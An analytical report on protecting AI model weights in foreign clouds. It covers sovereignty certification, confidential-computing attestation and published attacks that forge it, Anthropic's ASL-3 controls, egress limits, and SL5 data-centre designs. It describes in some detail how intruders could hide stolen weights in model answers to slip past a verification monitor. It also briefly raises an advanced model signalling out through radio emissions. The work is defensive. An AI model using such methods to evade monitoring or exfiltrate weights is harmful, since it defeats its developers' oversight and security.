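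The certificate is meant to protect the customer's data, but an AI customer may not own the model it uses. A developer that rents machines for training is the customer, so the certificate covers its weights and training data. If a ministry buys access to a ready-made model, the certificate covers the ministry's questions and the answers it receives. The weights belong to the developer, which needs its own contract with the provider to protect them.

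C5:2026 comes somewhat closer to the needs of AI tenants. It adds criteria on confidential computing, separating customers from one another and listing software components. The section on encryption key management grows from two controls to 14, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*. Stronger key management would help protect stored model weights.

CADA covers AI services as well as ordinary cloud computing, but Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the proposal does not specify whether requirements will differ between, for example, access to a model and computing power for training. The proposal also does not restrict who may build the new data centres it is meant to encourage, so an American company could own one.

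European-owned cloud providers would still depend on American chips. The US government could refuse to license exports of the next generation of chips, as it can for G42, even if it could not access data on the machines already installed.

### Whether ownership rules improve security

Supporters of ownership rules can cite Carniaux's testimony. A firewall does not stop a court order, and a customer may never learn that the order exists. Encryption solves much of the problem for stored files, but not for everything a cloud has to process. Using a provider outside US jurisdiction, whose American suppliers have no technical access, prevents a form of disclosure that Microsoft says it cannot rule out. S3NS shows that France can get this protection without giving up American technology.

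Opponents of ownership rules argue that these rules do not prevent attacks that use stolen passwords, and that large providers see more attacks and can spend more on defence. AWS says it blocked more than 300 million ransomware attempts in 2025, but outsiders cannot check this figure. Rules that push a hospital from a well-defended American cloud to a weaker local one may protect it from a rare court order but leave it more exposed to criminals, who attack every day.

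The rules also protect local firms. Google's representative told the National Assembly that SecNumCloud shuts his company out of the French market for sensitive data, and that the French state is the largest shareholder in Thales, which controls S3NS. He has an interest in making the first complaint, but both points matter. The government that writes the standard and grants the certificate also profits if S3NS succeeds. This does not show that ANSSI was lenient, and five years of work suggests it was not, but publishing more of the test results would make its independence easier to believe.

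A large provider is not necessarily secure, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed. SecNumCloud's separation of S3NS from Google should help contain a breach of Google's main cloud. This benefit comes from technical separation, which a government could also require of an American-owned cloud. Ownership rules add protection against legal orders and corporate pressure. They are therefore most worthwhile for data that the US government might want and that a cloud must process unencrypted, while the case for applying them to data such as school timetables is weak.

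European certification rules leave the host government's powers intact. De Bilbao reminded the inquiry that, under a 2023 EU regulation, a member state's authorities can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. Google receives nearly 15,000 official requests a year in France and answers about 80 per cent of them. If an American developer moved its model weights to a French-owned cloud, the US government would find them harder to reach, but the French authorities could still send the provider such an order.

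## Encrypted computing on AI chips and the attacks on it

Confidential computing is meant to stop a cloud provider's administrators, or a government that gives them orders, from copying a model while it runs. Microsoft's president said in 2024 that this was not yet possible for model weights, but by September 2025 Microsoft and Google offered Nvidia's H100 chips with this protection, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Over the following year, researchers broke the protection several times, in some cases with equipment that cost less than a good laptop.

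### One job, from start-up to answer

Suppose an American developer wants to run a model in Abu Dhabi. It sends an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps the decryption key on its own servers in the United States. The machine in Abu Dhabi has a main processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD, and several GPUs, the AI chips that do the model's arithmetic.

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, a protected part of the server with its own operating system. As the software loads, the CPU measures it, producing a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone had altered the software.
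2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report on its start-up code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. As *PAL*M* (2026) explains, the virtual machine has no reason to trust the GPU before it has this report.
3. The CPU issues its own signed report, which includes the fingerprint. The signature traces back to a secret that the manufacturer fixed in that particular chip, so anyone with the manufacturer's certificates can check it.
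4. The developer's key server checks both signatures, compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects, and confirms that the firmware is current. If anything is wrong, it withholds the key and the provider is left with an unreadable file.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key over an encrypted connection that should end inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the short trip to the GPU.
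6. Users' questions arrive encrypted and the answers leave encrypted.

The third and fourth steps are remote attestation, which cannot show whether the program is safe. The developer's software will pass every check even if it has a flaw that lets a user download the weights.

### From one GPU to many

A large model runs on several GPUs that constantly exchange data, usually over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. The H100 does not encrypt this traffic, so a tenant that wants to protect it has to send it through the CPU, which is much slower, or rent every GPU in the server and treat the links between them as private.

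Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, encrypt the links. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe how a provider can divide an eight-GPU B300 server among tenants in groups of one, two, four or eight. Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* predicted that it would, while Yin and Wang say the chip blocks unauthorised access to the memory without encrypting it. If the memory is unencrypted, an attacker who tapped it directly could read the data, but this is hard to do because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor.

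Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs in many servers. Each server needs its own attestation and is another place from which the weights could leak. The two main performance studies of Blackwell test at most one server with eight GPUs, so neither measures encrypted traffic between servers. The public evidence for encrypted computing is therefore much stronger for running finished models than for training the largest ones.

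### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data, because everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU has to go through an encrypted staging area. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that encryption also reduces the capacity of the links between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent.

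| Work | Chips | Speed lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| The same model | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Serving a small model, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Serving a model at a low, steady rate | B300 | 1% |
| Serving models under heavy load, standard software | B300 | 13–27% |

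Most of the large losses in speed occur because confidential mode stops standard serving software from copying one batch of results out of the GPU while the next calculation is under way, so the GPU has to wait. In one B300 test, Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed by turning off a single scheduling option. Asad and Grunseid used patched software to reduce the loss on a single B200 to under 1 per cent.

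Few developers would refuse the protection if it reduced performance by 1 to 3 per cent, but with a 30 per cent loss they would need about 43 per cent more chips to serve the same customers. The loss may also grow with each generation of hardware, because GPUs are getting faster while the encrypted path is not. With the same software and model, the loss was about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell chip and about 26 per cent on the B300.

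Loading a model can also be slow. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader redesigned for confidential mode. Load time matters at a site that erases its keys in an emergency, because it has to reload every model afterwards.

Employees of two confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala Network, wrote the studies. They have a commercial reason to show that the overhead is small, but both studies report bad results along with good ones. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Asad and Grunseid also state that they assumed the security and measured only the overhead.

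### What a tenant can check in a working system

Phala Network makes dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX, Intel's version of confidential computing. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, used dstack to run two tenants at once on a B300 server, with two GPUs each. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs and could not see the host's management network.

| A tenant can check | A tenant cannot check |
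|---|---|
| The CPU's report on the virtual machine | The program that divides the GPUs among tenants |
| Each GPU's report, and that it is in confidential mode | That program's settings |
| Whether the links between its GPUs are healthy | The routing tables that decide where traffic on those links can go |

Encrypting the links should limit what an intruder could learn from misdirected traffic, but the tenant has to trust the provider's account of the routing. A tenant that rents a single GPU with no such links does not have this problem. Someone who only uses the finished service may be able to check even less, depending on how much information the tenant shares.

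A genuine report from a protected machine also doesn't prove that the developer is connected to that machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised server after the client had verified a legitimate one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. A developer that sent its decryption key over such a connection might deliver it to an intruder.

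### Attacks that need a visit to the server

The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It lets an intruder observe or interfere with the encrypted data that passes between the CPU and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | What it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on older DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
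| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX, on DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | The same three technologies, on DDR5 memory | $159 in parts |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects parts of a program rather than a whole virtual machine, and SEV-SNP is AMD's equivalent of TDX. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the two DDR4 attacks at between $50 and $1,000. The price of Battering RAM's interposer comes from KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM team work. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the interposer could behave normally at first and be switched to malicious behaviour later, so a check when the server starts would not necessarily find it.

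*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these attacks to work on the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had estimated that tapping server memory would cost about $170,000, which made such attacks seem unlikely. The TEE.fail attack used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats a report that the attack takes three minutes, though the intruder must also control the server's operating system.

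With this access, the team extracted the key that authenticates an Intel machine's attestation reports. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's checks rated it as trustworthy. Anyone with the key can use any computer to sign a report falsely stating that the computer is protected. The team then combined forged CPU evidence with a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer, which let them pass the checks while running work with no protection, without having to break the GPU. Two of the applications they defeated used dstack, and one of these was a front end for a language model.

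Servers check that their memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, so old data still decrypts normally. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap in *DDRop* with an interposer that makes the memory silently ignore new data, so the processor carries on with the old. In TDX's default mode, they read another customer's memory and left no sign of tampering. They could also make their own virtual machine produce a valid report with the fingerprint of somebody else's trusted software, even in TDX's stronger optional mode.

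The forged report is the worse result for a model developer, because an intruder could start a machine with a backdoor, pass it off as running the developer's own software, and wait for the developer to send the key. The effect on AMD's technology was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The team, which includes a Google researcher, has released its designs, so an attacker would not have to repeat the research.

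Chip makers weakened this protection when they adapted it for servers. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current servers always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted text under the same key. An observer who sees the same encrypted text twice at one address can tell that the data was the same both times, and can sometimes work out what it was. Intel's older version for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Chuang and colleagues say it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte after the change. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix this in existing processors with an update, so servers already in the Gulf will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

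### Attacks that need only software

AMD's SEV-SNP has also failed against attackers without physical access to the machine. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gives a malicious cloud host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and lets it forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeds every time. It abuses start-up firmware that the provider controls and that AMD's design assumes may be hostile. AMD accepted the finding and issued updates for three generations of processors.

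A second attack on the same part of the chip followed in September. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can again read and change protected memory or forge reports.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that software alone could extract the secret seed used for attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An update may stop attackers from extracting such a secret, but it cannot replace one that is fixed in the chip. A developer that still accepts Milan attestation reports cannot be sure that they come from a real Milan processor.

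Software attacks are easier to fix than physical ones, because the developer can withhold its key until the provider installs the update. But the ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before it became public. A state that had found the same flaw could have used it throughout that time, and the attestation reports would have looked normal.

### Why the makers' exclusion matters abroad

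Intel and AMD take responsibility for defending against software attacks by a cloud host, but not against physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its earlier position that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

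This limit is reasonable for a chip maker, and both companies had stated it before the attacks. They expect the data centre's operator to guard the hardware, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. A developer at home can tolerate this gap in protection if a provider it knows well employs everyone who can reach the servers. At a site abroad, a foreign partner may employ them, and the host government can order that partner to give it access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list government-compelled access, dishonest technicians and tampering in transit among the ways an interposer could get into a server.

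TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software and physical access to its hardware, so it matters a great deal whether one company controls both. If Microsoft runs the software in a building that G42 owns, a local technician can reach the memory slots but not Microsoft's administrator accounts, and a distant administrator cannot insert a circuit board. A state-linked group would have to bribe the technician and also steal an administrator's login. A leading intelligence service could do both, but that would be harder and riskier than doing either alone.

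That protection disappears if the local company also operates the servers, as G42 may do with the chips it now has permission to buy. The host government could then obtain both kinds of access with one order. A developer that relies on confidential computing abroad should therefore prefer a site where different companies control the building and the software, even though this makes it harder to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong.

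Guarding the site is also not enough if the developer accepts attestation reports from any genuine processor. An intelligence service could buy a server, extract its attestation key in its own laboratory, and use that key to impersonate a protected machine in Abu Dhabi. The service would still need a way to get the developer's key server to communicate with the impostor, but it could take its time extracting the key.

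### Site-bound keys, guards and sealed hardware

One defence is to release decryption keys only to particular processors in a particular building. Chuang and colleagues recommend letting customers list the individual CPUs they know are in secure locations. A key stolen from any other machine is then useless, so the attacker has to get to a server on the list. Several blockchain projects began to adopt such lists or location checks after TEE.fail.

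Somebody has to decide which machines belong on the list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machine, as well as the chip's own report, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns assurance about the data centre where a confidential virtual machine runs. Under either approach, the developer must again trust an organisation, and it gains very little if the landlord gives the endorsement. The developer would do better to send its own engineer to record each processor and inspect the memory slots before the server first starts, and to remove a machine from the list whenever someone opens it.

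Guarded rooms help because every interposer attack requires physical access to the server. But installing DDRop takes only minutes, so monthly inspections would probably come too late. The useful precautions are cameras that the provider monitors from another country, and a rule that no technician works on a server alone. To be any better than Microsoft's digital escorts, the second person should work for a different employer and know what a normal memory module looks like.

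Tamper detection can protect an unattended server. A sealed case with sensors can erase the keys and cut the power as soon as someone opens it. Banks have long kept their most important keys in small devices that work this way. An AI server is much harder to seal because it needs a lot of cooling and frequent repairs. If every repair wipes the machine, operators will be tempted to turn the sensors off. The seal also doesn't protect against an interposer installed during shipping.

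A more ambitious idea is a secure weight module, a tamper-proof device built specifically to hold model weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a proposal to "design and build" the secure weight module ranked eighth. No provider is publicly known to offer such a module for frontier models. Weights are useful only when they reach the chips that compute with them, so the module must either contain those chips or send them the weights over a link that an intruder cannot read. The second option would depend on the same confidential computing that researchers have repeatedly broken.

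### Whether governments accept attestation

No government is publicly known to accept a chip's attestation report in place of an audit or inspection of a data centre abroad. FedRAMP relies on outside assessors, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have. Germany's C5:2026 includes criteria on confidential computing, but an auditor decides whether the provider meets them. The closest thing to an exception is G42's pilot scheme to give US officials cryptographic evidence of where its chips are and what they are processing.

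Governments have good reason to be cautious, because a forged report looks exactly like a real one and a normal report does not show which country the machine is in. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a European ministry that wants protection from US legal orders would be relying on them to say which machines are genuine.

Attestation could still make inspections more useful. An inspector could record every processor at a site during a visit, and the government could request fresh reports from those processors every day until the next visit. If a processor disappeared from the reports or its software changed without explanation, officials would have a reason to return early.

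## Anthropic's requirements for the clouds that hold its model weights

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it depends partly on those companies' security. The US government keeps its licence conditions for chips in the Gulf secret, but Anthropic publishes much of the security standard that it applies to its own systems and expects its partners to match. It activated this standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025.

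The ASL-3 standard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that requires stronger protection for more capable models. It applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was that capable, but could not rule it out. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's monitoring and keep asking until it helped. The standard was therefore designed mainly to stop terrorists and criminals, which explains much of what it leaves out.

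### The controls

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. To access model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one employee's account would still need to deceive or recruit somebody else.

Employees' computers run only software that Anthropic has approved, which stops most ordinary malware. Engineers have to cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviews. Anthropic also collects its security logs in one place, where software scans them for suspicious activity, and sets out decoys for intruders. Anthropic (2026) planned to include fake model weights among the decoys.

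Many of these measures are common at careful companies. Anthropic considered its egress limit more unusual and called the first version "preliminary". It also said it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The figure of 100 is hard to interpret without knowing how many exceptions there were.

### The attackers it leaves out

ASL-3 promises to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The 2025 standard specifies which attackers this covers.

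| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 in May 2025? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal gangs and terrorist groups | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
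| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |

The standard therefore covers a state-linked group that exploits well-known flaws at thousands of companies, but not one that sets out to steal Claude's weights. It probably also excludes an operation like Storm-0558's, which forged logins with a stolen Microsoft key, because it doesn't cover states that use new methods of attack against the company.

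Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in the same month that it activated the standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May 2025 it excluded everyone with access to the systems that process weights, whether or not a state had recruited them. The two-person rule is aimed at these people, but Anthropic does not claim that it is a good enough defence against them.

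In 2025 Anthropic justified excluding the strongest attackers from its standard by saying that tests should confirm the model would not make them much more dangerous. This reasoning is plausible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories has little use for help meant for beginners. But it does not address other reasons a state might want the weights, such as saving the cost of training, helping its own companies catch up, or looking for weaknesses in a model that its rivals use.

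### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models and how it controls them.

The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), says the company kept ASL-3 as a name and a goal but dropped the fixed list of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". This is defensible, because attackers change their methods faster than a company can revise a formal policy, and a team that has to satisfy a list may neglect something more useful. But customers and regulators now have less to compare Anthropic's conduct against.

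The exclusions stayed much the same, but Anthropic changed its explanation for them. It now says that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is franker than the one it gave in 2025, and more useful to anyone deciding whether to put the weights in a building that a foreign intelligence service can reach.

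The report describes ten of the controls. Some would help against stolen logins. Administrators with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the login is valid. Someone with a forged login would also need access to one of those networks. Other controls stop employees from copying weights to storage outside Anthropic's protected systems.

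In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February, but says it cannot guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. In a later risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

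Anthropic at first paid less attention to data centres. In 2025 its description of physical attacks covered break-ins at its offices and pressure on its employees, but not tampering with servers. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own. These goals are part of a wider set of improvements due by July 2027.

### What the partner clouds have to do

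The 2025 standard required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria in another company's environment. In its report, Anthropic said that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and gave examples.

| Subject | Anthropic's own systems | Examples for partners |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Hardware security keys | Multifactor authentication |
| Access to weights | Approval by a second person, for a limited time | Access approval; permissions based on a person's role |
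| Software | Only approved programs on employees' computers; signed code | Code review by several people; integrity checks |
| Separation | Divided networks | Logical separation |
| Insiders | Protection against those without access to weight systems | "Insider threat protections" |
| Monitoring | Central logs, automatic alerts and decoys | Audit logs |
| Testing | Penetration tests and rewards for finding flaws | Penetration tests |
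| Outgoing data | Egress limits | None named |

The list for partners is not exhaustive, so their contracts may include egress limits. Their omission from the report is still odd, because Anthropic thought egress limits took special advantage of the size of its weights. The report also does not explain who decides whether a partner's controls are equivalent. The weight security section of the February 2026 report describes Anthropic's own controls and has no separate list for partners.

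A larger ambiguity is whether Anthropic's promise of protection from corporate espionage teams covers teams sent by its own cloud providers. In a dispute on the online forum LessWrong, Habryka, a critic of Anthropic's policy, argued that the company was probably breaking it, because a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could send such a team to the machines that run Claude. He thought this unlikely to happen, but pointed out that the promise made no exception for it.

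Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company extended ASL-3 protection to all its deployments, including those in partners' clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said instead that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. On his reading, people with authorised access at a cloud provider could count as insiders, like Anthropic's own staff.

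Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees. He estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers might expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy excludes the larger group of people with access to "systems that process model weights", and Karnofsky said he was not sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. He said he would push for the next version to clarify this. The February 2026 report repeats the definition and does not specify whose employees it covers.

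Habryka's argument about the wording is more convincing. Karnofsky also doubted that executives at a cloud company would approve such a theft, and he is probably right, at least for now. Abroad, however, a technician who works for the landlord and can open the servers is more worrying. ASL-3 does not cover the threat of a government recruiting this technician to steal Claude. The standard excludes insiders, and even if the technician doesn't count as one, it also excludes states that target Anthropic, as that government would be doing.

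The published standard also makes no distinction between countries. Clinton's reply implies that a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have to meet the same requirements as one in Virginia. That is reassuring as a minimum, but it does not account for the host government's extra powers. Microsoft has said it uses its chips in the UAE to provide access to models including Anthropic's. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it allows its weights to be stored there, or under what conditions.

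A developer also sees less of how its model is used when the model runs in a government's closed network. US agencies use a version of Claude called Claude Gov in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Users need security clearances and have to work from approved networks, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was not monitoring how they used the model. That may be acceptable when the developer trusts the government. If a foreign government wanted the same privacy, Anthropic would have to rely much more heavily on safeguards it could not observe.

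### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit gives the defender time to notice a theft. The minimum time to copy a file is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ limit in bits per second.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
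| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At the first rate, a thief would finish overnight. At 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than a week, which is long enough for the security team to catch it if somebody is watching the traffic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shorten all these times.

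The operator cannot set the limit too low, because customers' answers leave by the same route. A site that runs models often sends out hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). If a site sends 500 gigabytes a day, it averages about 46 megabits a second, so the limit has to be at least that high, and higher to cope with busy hours. A thief who could use all 46 megabits a second would have the whole terabyte in two days.

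This floor rises with the number of customers, and with services that produce images, speech or video instead of text, so the busiest sites will tend to have the weakest limits. An operator can do better by setting a separate limit for each type of traffic, so that the maintenance connection cannot carry as much as the one for answers. It can also check that whatever leaves on the answer connection looks like an answer, although a careful thief would respond by hiding the weights inside the answers.

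### Checking the answers for stolen weights

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a way to detect the theft of model weights through a model's answers. They assume that an intruder already controls the server running the model and has an accomplice who poses as a customer. The server slightly alters its answers so that their wording encodes pieces of the weights, which the accomplice reassembles.

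A model produces text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same question and seed should produce the same tokens. However, chips may add numbers in a different order when they are busy, which causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a token.

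The proposed system uses this near-repeatability in three steps.

1. A gateway between the servers and the internet records each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server, with a trusted copy of the model, checks a random sample of the answers. It can check all the tokens in an answer at once, which is much faster than writing the answer again.
3. It flags tokens that the model would hardly ever have chosen with that seed, and the security team investigates.

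The intruder can then avoid detection only by making changes that look like rounding errors. An intruder who could choose freely from a vocabulary of V tokens could hide log₂(V) bits of data in each token, or 17 bits for a vocabulary of 131,072. Where rounding could plausibly produce only two tokens, the choice between them carries one bit. Usually only one token is plausible, so the intruder can't hide any data in it.

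The researchers tested four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they found that an intruder would have to keep hidden data below 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity to avoid detection, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about that much data each day would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the developer might have replaced the model with a better one.

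The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and its introduction as 0.01 per cent. A security team could face a hundred times as many false alarms at the higher rate, and would be more likely to start ignoring alarms. The tested models are also far smaller than a frontier model.

The design depends on several assumptions that are harder to guarantee abroad. The gateway must be the only way out, the logs must be accurate, and nobody may tamper with the verification server or predict which answers it will check. The scheme does not protect against someone removing a drive, and an intruder in the control plane might copy the weights from storage without altering any of the model's answers. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, so it needs at least as much protection as the machines it checks. A developer could keep that server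 in its own country, where the data centre's owner could not reach it, but would then have to send customers' questions and answers across the border, which some host governments and customers would forbid.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a related technique that confirms answers come from a particular set of weights, mainly to catch intruders who alter a model after training. By October 2026 the company had a prototype running on its production systems. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had exposed one harmless fault. Anthropic has not said whether the prototype covers partners' clouds or how reliably it would detect stolen weights.

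### Who has checked

Anthropic holds several standard security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required outside audits and have the usual limits of an audit. Outside auditors examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hires specialists to test its systems by attacking them. It has summarised this work but has not published the auditors' findings, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problems were or whether the tests included a partner's data centre.

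The risk reports have had some independent scrutiny, though on a different subject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR saw some unpublished material, which shows that Anthropic can let outsiders examine sensitive evidence without making it public. Reviewers of weight security could similarly ask to see the partners' contracts and the list of exceptions.

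Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has also promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. If a model runs abroad, those evaluators would need access to the cloud provider's site and records as well as Anthropic's.

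## Designs for data centres that could resist the strongest states

Anthropic's published standard does not cover states that set out to steal its models. Two designs from 2026 are meant to stop those states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft set of requirements for companies that develop frontier models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a sealed site that only runs finished models. Both aim for SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, and both are plans for future buildings.

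### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include AI developers, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders. The draft's named contributors include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Rob Joyce, who sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

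The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker in RAND's strongest class, with about 1,000 experts, years to work, up to $1 billion to spend and access that its government has built up over decades. The Task Force expects a state to make this effort when a developer comes close to automating AI research. By then, it argues, a model may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product.

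The protected network has no outside connections, so a developer could use a model there for its own research but could not sell access to it. The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so its first draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, the control catalogue that FedRAMP also uses. For each control it selects, it reprints the official text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue lets organisations choose where to install double-door entrances, while the draft specifies every entrance and exit of a protected area. It covers 43 controls in ten families, the largest being communications (11 controls) and the supply chain (nine). These are in addition to the hundreds of controls in existing high-security baselines. The building construction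 rules are separate because the catalogue has no direct equivalent. The Task Force took them from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms where staff handle secret intelligence.

### What has to start years ahead

| Area | What the draft requires | Why a developer cannot leave it until later |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; radio shielding; filtered power; windows only where safety rules demand them | The shielding is part of the structure |
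| Racks | Shielded enclosures for machines that process protected models | Power, cooling and cables all have to pass through the shield |
| Network | Weights in isolated "enclaves", with a hardware cap on outgoing data | Researchers have to change how they train and study models |
| Chips | Memory that the host server cannot read; encrypted links; tamper protection | Designers must include these before a chip goes to the factory |
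| Staff | Five levels of vetting; two people present in protected areas | Recruiting and checking enough people takes time |
| Suppliers | Inspection of critical parts; security terms that also bind subcontractors | The terms have to be in the contracts before anyone makes the parts |

The design includes shielding because working electronics give off faint radio signals, which an eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into data. The rack specification calls for a 100-decibel reduction across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The Task Force also worries that an advanced model could deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out. The Task Force has not decided whether every rack needs to meet the full specification.

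A weight enclave is an isolated network inside a larger isolated network. It contains only the machines that need the weights, all in a single building. Nobody can write and run code there interactively, because every program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. The enclave also has a cap on outgoing data that works even if an intruder controls the software, and anything over the cap has to leave on encrypted drives. Outside the enclave, researchers and their AI models can run experimental code in confined environments.

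The larger network is called "air-gapped", but it can connect several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The Task Force lists as an open question whether this would stop a state.

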